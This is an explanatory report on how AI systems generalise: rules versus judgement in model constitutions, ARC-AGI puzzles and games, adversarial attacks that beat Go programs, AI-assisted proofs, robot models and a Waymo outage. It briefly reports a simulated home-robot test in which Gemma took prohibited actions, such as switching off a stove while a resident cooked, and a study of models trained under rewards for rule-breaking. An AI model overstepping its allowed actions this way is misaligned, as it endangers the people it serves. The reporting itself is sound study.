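AI companies have moved towards teaching reasons and judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (October 2026) reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that written instructions cannot cover every situation and that more capable models need judgement for the rest. It is also looking into ways to train models to understand why its principles matter. It has kept firm boundaries and human oversight.

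Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude. Its constitution, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), puts less weight on ethical theorising than on Claude "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context". This is very close to Ryle's distinction. *Living constitutions* (2026) notes that the document gives reasons for every value and rule and generally favours good judgement over rigid rules. But the constitution also bans some actions outright, including helping to make weapons of mass destruction, attacking infrastructure and undermining human oversight of AI.

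The findings of Kutasov and colleagues support teaching reasons, but other evidence is less favourable. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, the models differed little in misconduct or honesty. The two studies do not directly conflict, because Khursheed and colleagues used a much smaller model and a rather artificial justification, and they tested whether good behaviour survives opposing rewards. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it extends to new situations, and reasons might help only with that.

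The main case for firm rules is that nobody can yet be sure that a model's judgement is good. Anthropic says it placed safety above ethics in Claude's constitution because its attempt to give Claude good values may have failed. A ban is also easier to check. An auditor can more easily establish whether a model helped to attack a power station than whether it weighed the considerations properly. And a model that may reconsider a rule whenever it finds a good argument can also be persuaded by a bad one. This risk matters most where a single error could be disastrous, so some wrong refusals may be worth accepting there. For everyday requests, a rigid rule would cause many small errors and prevent only a few.

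A model still needs judgment to apply a firm rule. It has to recognise when a request to test a company's network is really a request for help with an attack, and the mistakes about the veteran's eligibility show that even explicit rules can be misapplied. But a ban leaves the model less to judge, because it only has to decide whether the case falls under the rule, not whether breaking the rule would be worth it this time.

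## Unfamiliar problems, games and learning during the task

Most of the tests described so far alter a familiar task. Another approach is to give a system an unfamiliar task and measure how quickly it learns. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence is this kind of learning, and he created a well-known series of puzzles to measure it.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

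Chollet uses the term *skill program* for a frozen procedure that performs one task, such as a trained chess network. He calls whatever produced the procedure the "intelligent system", which in this case is the training method. A network may therefore play superbly even though its training method, which needed millions of games, shows little intelligence. Ryle would say that a marksman who had stopped learning from his shots had only a habit, but Chollet would still credit him with skill.

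A system deserves more credit, on Chollet's account, if the test demands more than the practice did. He measures this with

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice cases, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If S takes 1,000 bits and 200 bits are enough to convert T into it, the difficulty is 0.2.

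For example, a learner might practise on all 144 products up to 12 × 12. A short multiplication program reproduces all of them and is probably shorter than a list of the answers. It would also compute 13 × 17, so the difficulty would be zero. If the learner had practised only 7 × 7, the shortest program would print 49 and contain almost nothing about multiplication.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers it as a useful guide for research and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical discussion written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

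### A library of stored programs

Chollet compares a language model to "a repository of vector programs" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests. In this report's terms, that would be a very large collection of templates. He thinks a prompt makes the model fetch one of millions of small programs it has absorbed from human writing and apply it to the input. In his view, such a system could become highly skilled at any task with suitable training data, but it could not adapt to a new one.

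Chollet pointed to language models' poor results on his first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o solved only 5 per cent in 2024, whereas programs that tried many combinations of operations had solved up to 50 per cent. Then a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7 per cent at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5 per cent at about $4,560 a puzzle. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

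Chollet concluded that o3 could adapt to novelty. He suggested that it searches among possible sequences of written steps, and so combines stored programs into new ones. He was speculating, since OpenAI had not published how o3 works. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. His original claim is also hard to test for large models, because one can explain any success by saying that the model had stored a suitable program, and any failure by saying that it had not. To test the claim, researchers would have to say in advance which programs are missing.

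### Three generations of ARC-AGI

In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, and that cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format and is harder for AI systems, but people with no training can solve all its puzzles.

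ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply that knowledge to increasingly difficult levels. Except for the earlier ARC-AGI-1 scores, the results in the table come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* and *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

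| Test | Earlier results | Results from the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024: 5%; o3 preview, December 2024: 87.5% | Claude Opus 5: 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winning competition entry, 2025: 24% | Claude Opus 5: 90.4%; winning competition entry: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026: 0.37% | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the model's earlier reasoning kept | – | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100%; Gemini 4 Argon: 97.5% |

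Yi-Chia Chen and the Austrian Fields Model Initiative won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2. Their system used open-source AI without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Doing these puzzles therefore does not require an expensive commercial model.

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not percentages of games solved. For each level, the score is

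(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1 under the original rules. A system that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. The very low scores at the launch therefore partly reflect a harsh formula. The baseline was at first the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

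About 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, took part in the human tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with its earlier reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

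People are still cheaper per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which is at least $171 a game, because 25 of the 135 games are public and the hidden set it played can contain at most the other 110. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. The formula does not reflect this difference because it counts only actions in the game, and a model can do any amount of computation between actions.

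High scores on new games are good evidence that models can do more than fetch a stored answer, but a new game can still be of a familiar type. Developers have been able to study the ARC-AGI-3 format since March 2026, and The Decoder's report on Opus 5 describes one sign that this matters. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as the previous best model, but it only tied with two other models on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of similar games. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, yet it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

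### Using a rule in other ways

A person who has worked out the rule of the grey cells can do more than fill in the next grid. She can spot a wrong answer, correct it or invent another example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can do the same, extending the research on potemkin understanding to rules that a model has to discover for itself. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model had to

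- write a Python program that carries out the rule,
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it,
- produce a new pair that follows it,
- repair a pair that breaks it, and
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

Five models attempted 400 public puzzles twice. They produced the correct grid for 63 to 89 per cent of them, but passed all five further tasks for only 21 to 58 per cent. Each model's rate fell by 25 to 52 percentage points. The ranking also changed, with Kimi K2.5 producing the fewest correct grids but passing all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tasks for only 1 to 8 per cent.

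Some of the drop is to be expected, because a model that passed each task 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The models did somewhat better than the same calculation would give for their scores on the separate tasks, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

Beger and colleagues tested whether five different tasks reveal more failures than five attempts at the same task. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. One round of five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for five attempts at a single task. Without the task of producing a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Most of these failures therefore came from unreliability that repeating one task would also have exposed, and only a few from an inability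 to use a rule in a new way.

The models also did each task in a new conversation, so they had to rediscover the rule each time, whereas a person who had just solved the puzzle would remember it. This matters for the study's claim that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed in only 21 per cent of cases on the public puzzles. But a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, so we should expect a low figure. The figure does show that most of the mistakes did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule. A better test of contradiction would give the model its own program and ask it to judge new pairs.

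The study has no human scores for the five tasks. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues produced the right grid, so the study does not show how many people could pass all five tasks. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings, and stronger models have since replaced several of them. The results are good evidence that one correct grid overstates how reliably those models could use a rule, but weaker evidence that they lacked the rule.

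### Superhuman Go programs and an encirclement

Playing against a particular model can reveal where it is weakest, which the creators of a puzzle cannot know. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Researchers trained another program solely to beat it. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo usually did not protect the ring until it was too late.

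The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without computer help. The weakness was therefore common to several programs, and a person could exploit it.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on such attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers then added positions from that attacker to the training data. Another attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move. The training helped, since the attackers won less often than they had against the original program, but it did not remove the weakness.

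The successful attacks differed in the shape of the stones inside the ring, which hardly affects the correct reply. Human players can easily deal with all of these attacks. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular forms of the attack without learning that rings in general can be captured. Similarly, Yudin's retrained addition network still failed at positions left out of its training.

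The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attackers could play enormous numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and no human champion has faced an opponent with that advantage. Yet an amateur who lost a ring this way would probably watch for the trick in the next game, while KataGo would play on in the same way until someone retrained it. The figures show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit repeatedly. They are from 2024, so they do not show how well current programs defend themselves.

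### New proofs in mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence on the other side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

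The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes a 76,000-line version that followed within a week and was also confirmed by computer checks.

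People contributed less to another result. Hugo Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture implies that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex shape are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because a smaller cube in the same orientation cannot cover two of its corners at once. According to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), researchers at Google Research and the University of Illinois have proved the three-dimensional case with Gemini 4 Carbon. They started from an equivalent question by Vladimir Boltyansky, which asks how many directions of light are needed to illuminate the shape's whole surface. The model then found the proof with minimal human involvement, and another system built on the same model translated it into Lean.

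Proof checking gives confidence in the result and also helps a model correct mistakes along the way. As with the Tower of Hanoi, small chances of error add up over a long chain of steps. If a model wrote 76,000 lines and had a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of a proof without mistakes would be about one in 2,000. A checker can identify a line that fails, so the model can repair it and carry on. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, because a checker will also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

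These results rule out the simplest kind of template, a table of stored answers, because nobody had found the proofs before. The results also count strongly against Chollet's older picture of a model that fetches a single program and applies it. A long proof of an open problem requires choosing among many methods, combining them and abandoning the ones that fail. However, a mathematician worked with the model on the Riemann proof, so that case alone does not show how much of the choosing Claude could have done by itself. The Hadwiger proof is better evidence of that.

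The models may only have recombined techniques from their training data. Most human proofs also rely largely on known techniques, and knowing which ones to combine is a large part of a mathematician's skill. Published proofs have a more serious limitation as evidence, because they don't show how often a model succeeds. A proof found after a thousand failed attempts is as valid as one found on the first attempt, and readers rarely learn how many other problems the same model failed to solve.

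The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov, quoted in Nakanune.ru, objects that AI systems solve only problems that people have already posed. Asking a good question is a different ability from answering one, so a proof doesn't show whether the system that produced it can ask good questions. ARC Prize also distinguishes the two abilities. Faisal reports that its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will involve tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

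### Uneven success in research

Results on ordinary research are less consistent. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed the research tasks that its staff gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these rates do not describe research as a whole.

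In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This distinction helps to explain the mathematical results. Developers can use a checker to verify a model's proofs during training, and the model can use one while it works, but no program can determine whether a research question is worth asking. The distinction does not explain all of OpenAI's figures, though. The agents did worst on the code that serves a model, even though its quality is fairly easy to verify by running and timing it.

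A test by Anthropic supports the distinction more directly. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model helped teams of scientists with research on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare earths, and graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. But the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Anthropic judged it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A scientist with this fault could be excellent at analysing results and still choose unpromising projects.

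### Learning from each performance

A model can pass Ryle's test of learning from earlier performances in three ways: it can learn in context from what is still in its input, it can save notes and read them later, or someone can update its weights. Researchers can compare the first two using the games of ARC-AGI-3, because the same model can play them with different kinds of memory.

In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model loses its reasoning after each action, except for any notes it chooses to keep. In the alternative set-up, its reasoning carries over between actions, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first.

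The table adds results for Schema, a set-up that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and plan its moves inside the program.

| Model and games | What carries over between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
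| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | The model's own notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Its reasoning, condensed when necessary | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | A tested program of the game's rules | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | The model's own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | Its reasoning, condensed when necessary | 98.6% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Schema's score is somewhat inflated because the developers reran the model at a higher setting on games where it had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

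The weights were the same in every comparison, which means much of the earlier difficulty came from limits on what the model could remember. Notes are a poor substitute for a full record because the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. More reasoning did not fully make up for this. With its reasoning carried over, Astra scored about 97 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, far more than at the highest setting with notes alone. Carrying over the reasoning was also cheaper.

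Within a game, Astra clearly passes Ryle's test. It kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In an experiment where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. The program is a world model in the sense used here, and it improved as the game went on. The scores do not show that playing one game made Astra better at the next.

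Updating the weights could provide that. An update can affect everything a model does later without taking up space in the input. But it usually requires many examples, and the model may learn too narrow a lesson from them. After two rounds of retraining, KataGo still lost to new versions of the encirclement. The models of Barzdukas and colleagues improved on questions about one year but not on questions about the next. A note such as "check whether the ring can be captured" might pass on a general lesson from a single defeat, but only to a system that can read it and apply it at the right moment, and KataGo cannot read text.

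### Do tools overcome distribution shift?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that a model cannot handle some unfamiliar inputs just by adjusting itself. For example, changing its weights will not let it answer a question about an event that happened after training unless the new data contain the answer. They make the same claim about exact calculations, such as multiplying very long numbers. An agent can instead look up the event and use a calculator for the multiplication.

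They state the argument in terms of sets. Let R be the inputs that a model could handle after some practical adjustment of its weights, and let E be those that some sequence of calls to outside resources would handle. The agent's reach is then

R ∪ E

which is larger than R whenever the resources add something. Wang and colleagues call this proposition "tautological by design". Its first example is convincing. The second is weaker, since a model can also extend its reach by writing out intermediate steps.

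The larger difficulty is that E contains every input for which a successful sequence of calls exists, whether or not the agent would find it. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions unaided, and a search engine would supply the answers to another 14. E then contains 94 of the questions. But if the agent fails to search on 7 of the 14, and is misled by needless searches on 10 of the 80, it will answer 77 correctly, fewer than without the search engine. Similarly, Ryle's chess pupil could memorise maxims and still fail to apply them when they were needed.

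Wang and colleagues recognise that tools are not enough. Under their definition, an agent must detect how an input is unfamiliar, choose between responses, use an outside resource, check the result and try again if the check fails. The responses it can choose from must include updating its weights. Taken literally, this definition excludes Astra as ARC Prize tested it. Many systems with tools would meet only part of the definition, so their argument does not show that the agents now in use can deal with unfamiliar inputs.

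The results from ARC-AGI-3 support a more limited claim. Schema greatly improved the scores of models whose weights did not change, and other set-ups have used the same idea. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, in which the agent may act on a proposed rule only if the rule reproduces the recorded history of the game. But software around a model can also contain templates. The Decoder's report on the launch describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using hand-designed software, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The designers had supplied the strategy, and it did not fit the new game.

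Chollet therefore accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for his test. Unlike the software in the Duke test, Schema prescribes a way of finding rules and leaves the rules themselves to the model. That method depends on quick and accurate feedback. A game shows at once whether a prediction was wrong, and Lean does the same for a proof. An agent that advises a patient or plans a company's research may wait months for a result and then be unable to tell whether its advice or plan caused it.

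## Vision systems, robots and vehicles outside their training conditions

Experimenters designed most of the changes described so far. In hospitals, homes and streets, distribution shift occurs unplanned, because scanners, furniture and traffic differ from place to place. Many tasks there, such as folding a shirt or crossing a busy junction, also take skill in the ordinary sense. Researchers measured the problem of distribution shift in image classifiers years before they did so in robots.

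### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, as did about 1 per cent of the NIH images. The researchers scored each network by the chance that it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from hospitals in Indiana.

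Networks could also identify which of the two places an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, using clues such as the metal markers technicians put in the picture. This was a powerful shortcut, because ranking every Mount Sinai image above all the others would have scored 0.861 without any information about the lungs.

The network may have scored lower in Indiana because patients there were harder to diagnose, so Zech and colleagues changed the mix of training images to test for the shortcut. When one source had ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, networks did better on held-out images from those sources than when the rates were equal, but they did no better in Indiana. Unlike the legend of the tank detector, this case is documented. It also differs from underspecification, because the shortcut helped the networks fit their training data.

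### New photographs of the same kinds of object

Image classifiers can lose accuracy even when nobody has identified a shortcut. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set.

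Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected, which made them slightly harder than intended. Correcting for the bias left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. But Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) found that trained people did equally well on the old and new photographs, so whatever made the new ones harder affected the models much more than people.

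Training on broader data changed the results. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. Alec Radford and colleagues (2021) compared it with an older network that was trained only on ImageNet and had the same accuracy on the original test.

| Test images | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The new photographs of 2019 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
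| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP generalised better or had simply been trained on more sketches. In 2023 they removed the training images that most resembled the test images and retrained the model. Its accuracy stayed high overall, so close matches could not explain most of the advantage. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles of image, training some models only on natural photographs. These models did much worse on drawings and other renditions, so a good part of CLIP's gain came from training on the same kind of image. That gain is still useful for classifying sketches, but it gives little assurance about kinds of image missing from the training data.

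### How a robot model turns images into movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls a robot from camera images and an instruction in words. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about five billion weights, developed by the company Physical Intelligence. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images, and sensors supply the angles of the robot's joints. A person adds an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".
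2. A model already trained on pictures and text processes these inputs.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a short sequence of movement commands.
4. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new pictures and repeats the calculation.

In training, the model learns from recorded robot movements. The aim is to maximise the average of

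log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | recent observations, context)

where π is the probability the model gives to the recorded commands a from time t to t + h, and the context includes the instruction. The random starting numbers help when there are several good ways to move. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into the cup. A model that starts from random numbers can produce either of the two good paths.

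This formula doesn't require a model to use every input. If a certain scene in the training data always comes with the same task, a model can ignore the instruction without scoring any worse, just as a network at the first fruit farm could ignore shape and rely on crate colour.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and food containers. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for barely visible differences in where the objects start (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*). *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of them.

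| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Blurred or noisy images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of the room camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

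Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were substantial, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance. But the tasks stayed the same, and a person who can lift a bowl can usually do so from a different starting posture.

The fairly good scores with reworded instructions are misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates dropped nearly to zero. The models tended to carry out the original task because they had learned to link each scene to a movement.

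Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they told a robot to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the dressing away, it closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". This result is weaker evidence than the request for tomato sauce, because there is no correct movement for "xxx" and the robot's training had not taught it to refuse.

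*LIBERO-PRO* reported that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90 per cent to zero when objects were in new positions. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks. It could also put a bowl on a stove in some changed positions where the older models failed. Its more varied training data may explain the difference, but it was also a larger model.

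To test the effect of varied training, Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its overall score on the changed tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. The score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed starting position. They made the training scenes with the same software as the test, so part of the gain probably came from making the test less new to the model, as with CLIP.

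A change in design helped more with the arm's starting position. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot currently observes, not in fixed room coordinates. It succeeded in 66.0 per cent of trials from changed starting positions and 69.7 per cent with a moved camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model scored 96.75 per cent on the ordinary tasks and 80.03 per cent on 10,030 changed ones, without further training on the changes. That model still lost about 17 points, though most models lost much more in 2025.

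### Homes and workplaces the robot had not seen

Simulated changes are easy to control but may not match the differences between real rooms. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even simple tasks in new settings or with new objects. In tests on physical robots in the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), the π0.5 model completed a three-step task 87 per cent of the time in the setting where it had received its final training, but 52 per cent of the time when the robot, the workspace or the placement of objects differed.

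Its successor, π0.7, did better. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed most of the instructions. In training, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 complied much more often than earlier models. This is good evidence that it used the instruction, since repeating the trained behaviour would have failed. It often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it had seen, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

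With robots, too, it can be hard to tell whether a task is unseen. The robot model π0.7 could not put a sweet potato in an air fryer when asked, but it could when a person coached it step by step. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data contained a clip of another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure which tasks are new, and argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills. That is reasonable, but opening the same appliance and putting in a different object requires very little recombination.

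Helix 2.5, the company Figure's model for humanoid robots, has probably undergone the strictest published trial in real homes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure tested it in 30 homes near San Francisco. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. They had trained for these three tasks elsewhere, but had never encountered the test homes, toys, towels or bedding. Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention as a failure.

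Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. Under the strict scoring, an attempt at tidying failed if even one toy was left on the floor.

Figure also tested an identical model without the initial training on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Infobae gives its success rate as 9 per cent and Леви gives 8.3. The much higher rate with the initial training shows that this training helped the robots cope with new homes, but the chores may still have been familiar. Figure says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, but the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, 1.9 per cent of one day's new video would be about 960 hours.

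Training in more varied rooms helps, but with diminishing returns. In the simulated kitchens of *RoboCasa365* (2026), a model trained in five kitchens succeeded in 29.6 per cent of its attempts in new ones. Training in 25 kitchens raised this to 39.6 per cent, and training in 2,500 to only 44.7 per cent.

New homes can also cause dangerous behaviour that testing in a single home would miss. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B as the controller of a simulated robot and household devices. In ten further homes, Gemma completed 73 of 174 tasks (42.0 per cent), compared with 60.3 per cent for the same tasks in the main house. A scripted program could do all of them. Gemma took prohibited actions in 15 trials in the other homes, but in none in the main house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

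The more reliable robots mostly work where people have limited the variety. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports from interviews with roboticists that warehouse systems for picking up goods succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Warehouses can be arranged around their robots, whereas homes change constantly. After several weeks of additional training, robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted loose parts into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96 per cent success rate (Infobae, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas*, 2026). Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, acknowledged that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*). The 96 per cent in the factories and the 56 per cent in homes therefore measure different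 abilities.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Some blocked other robotaxis, and Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

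Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with unlit traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog of requests formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

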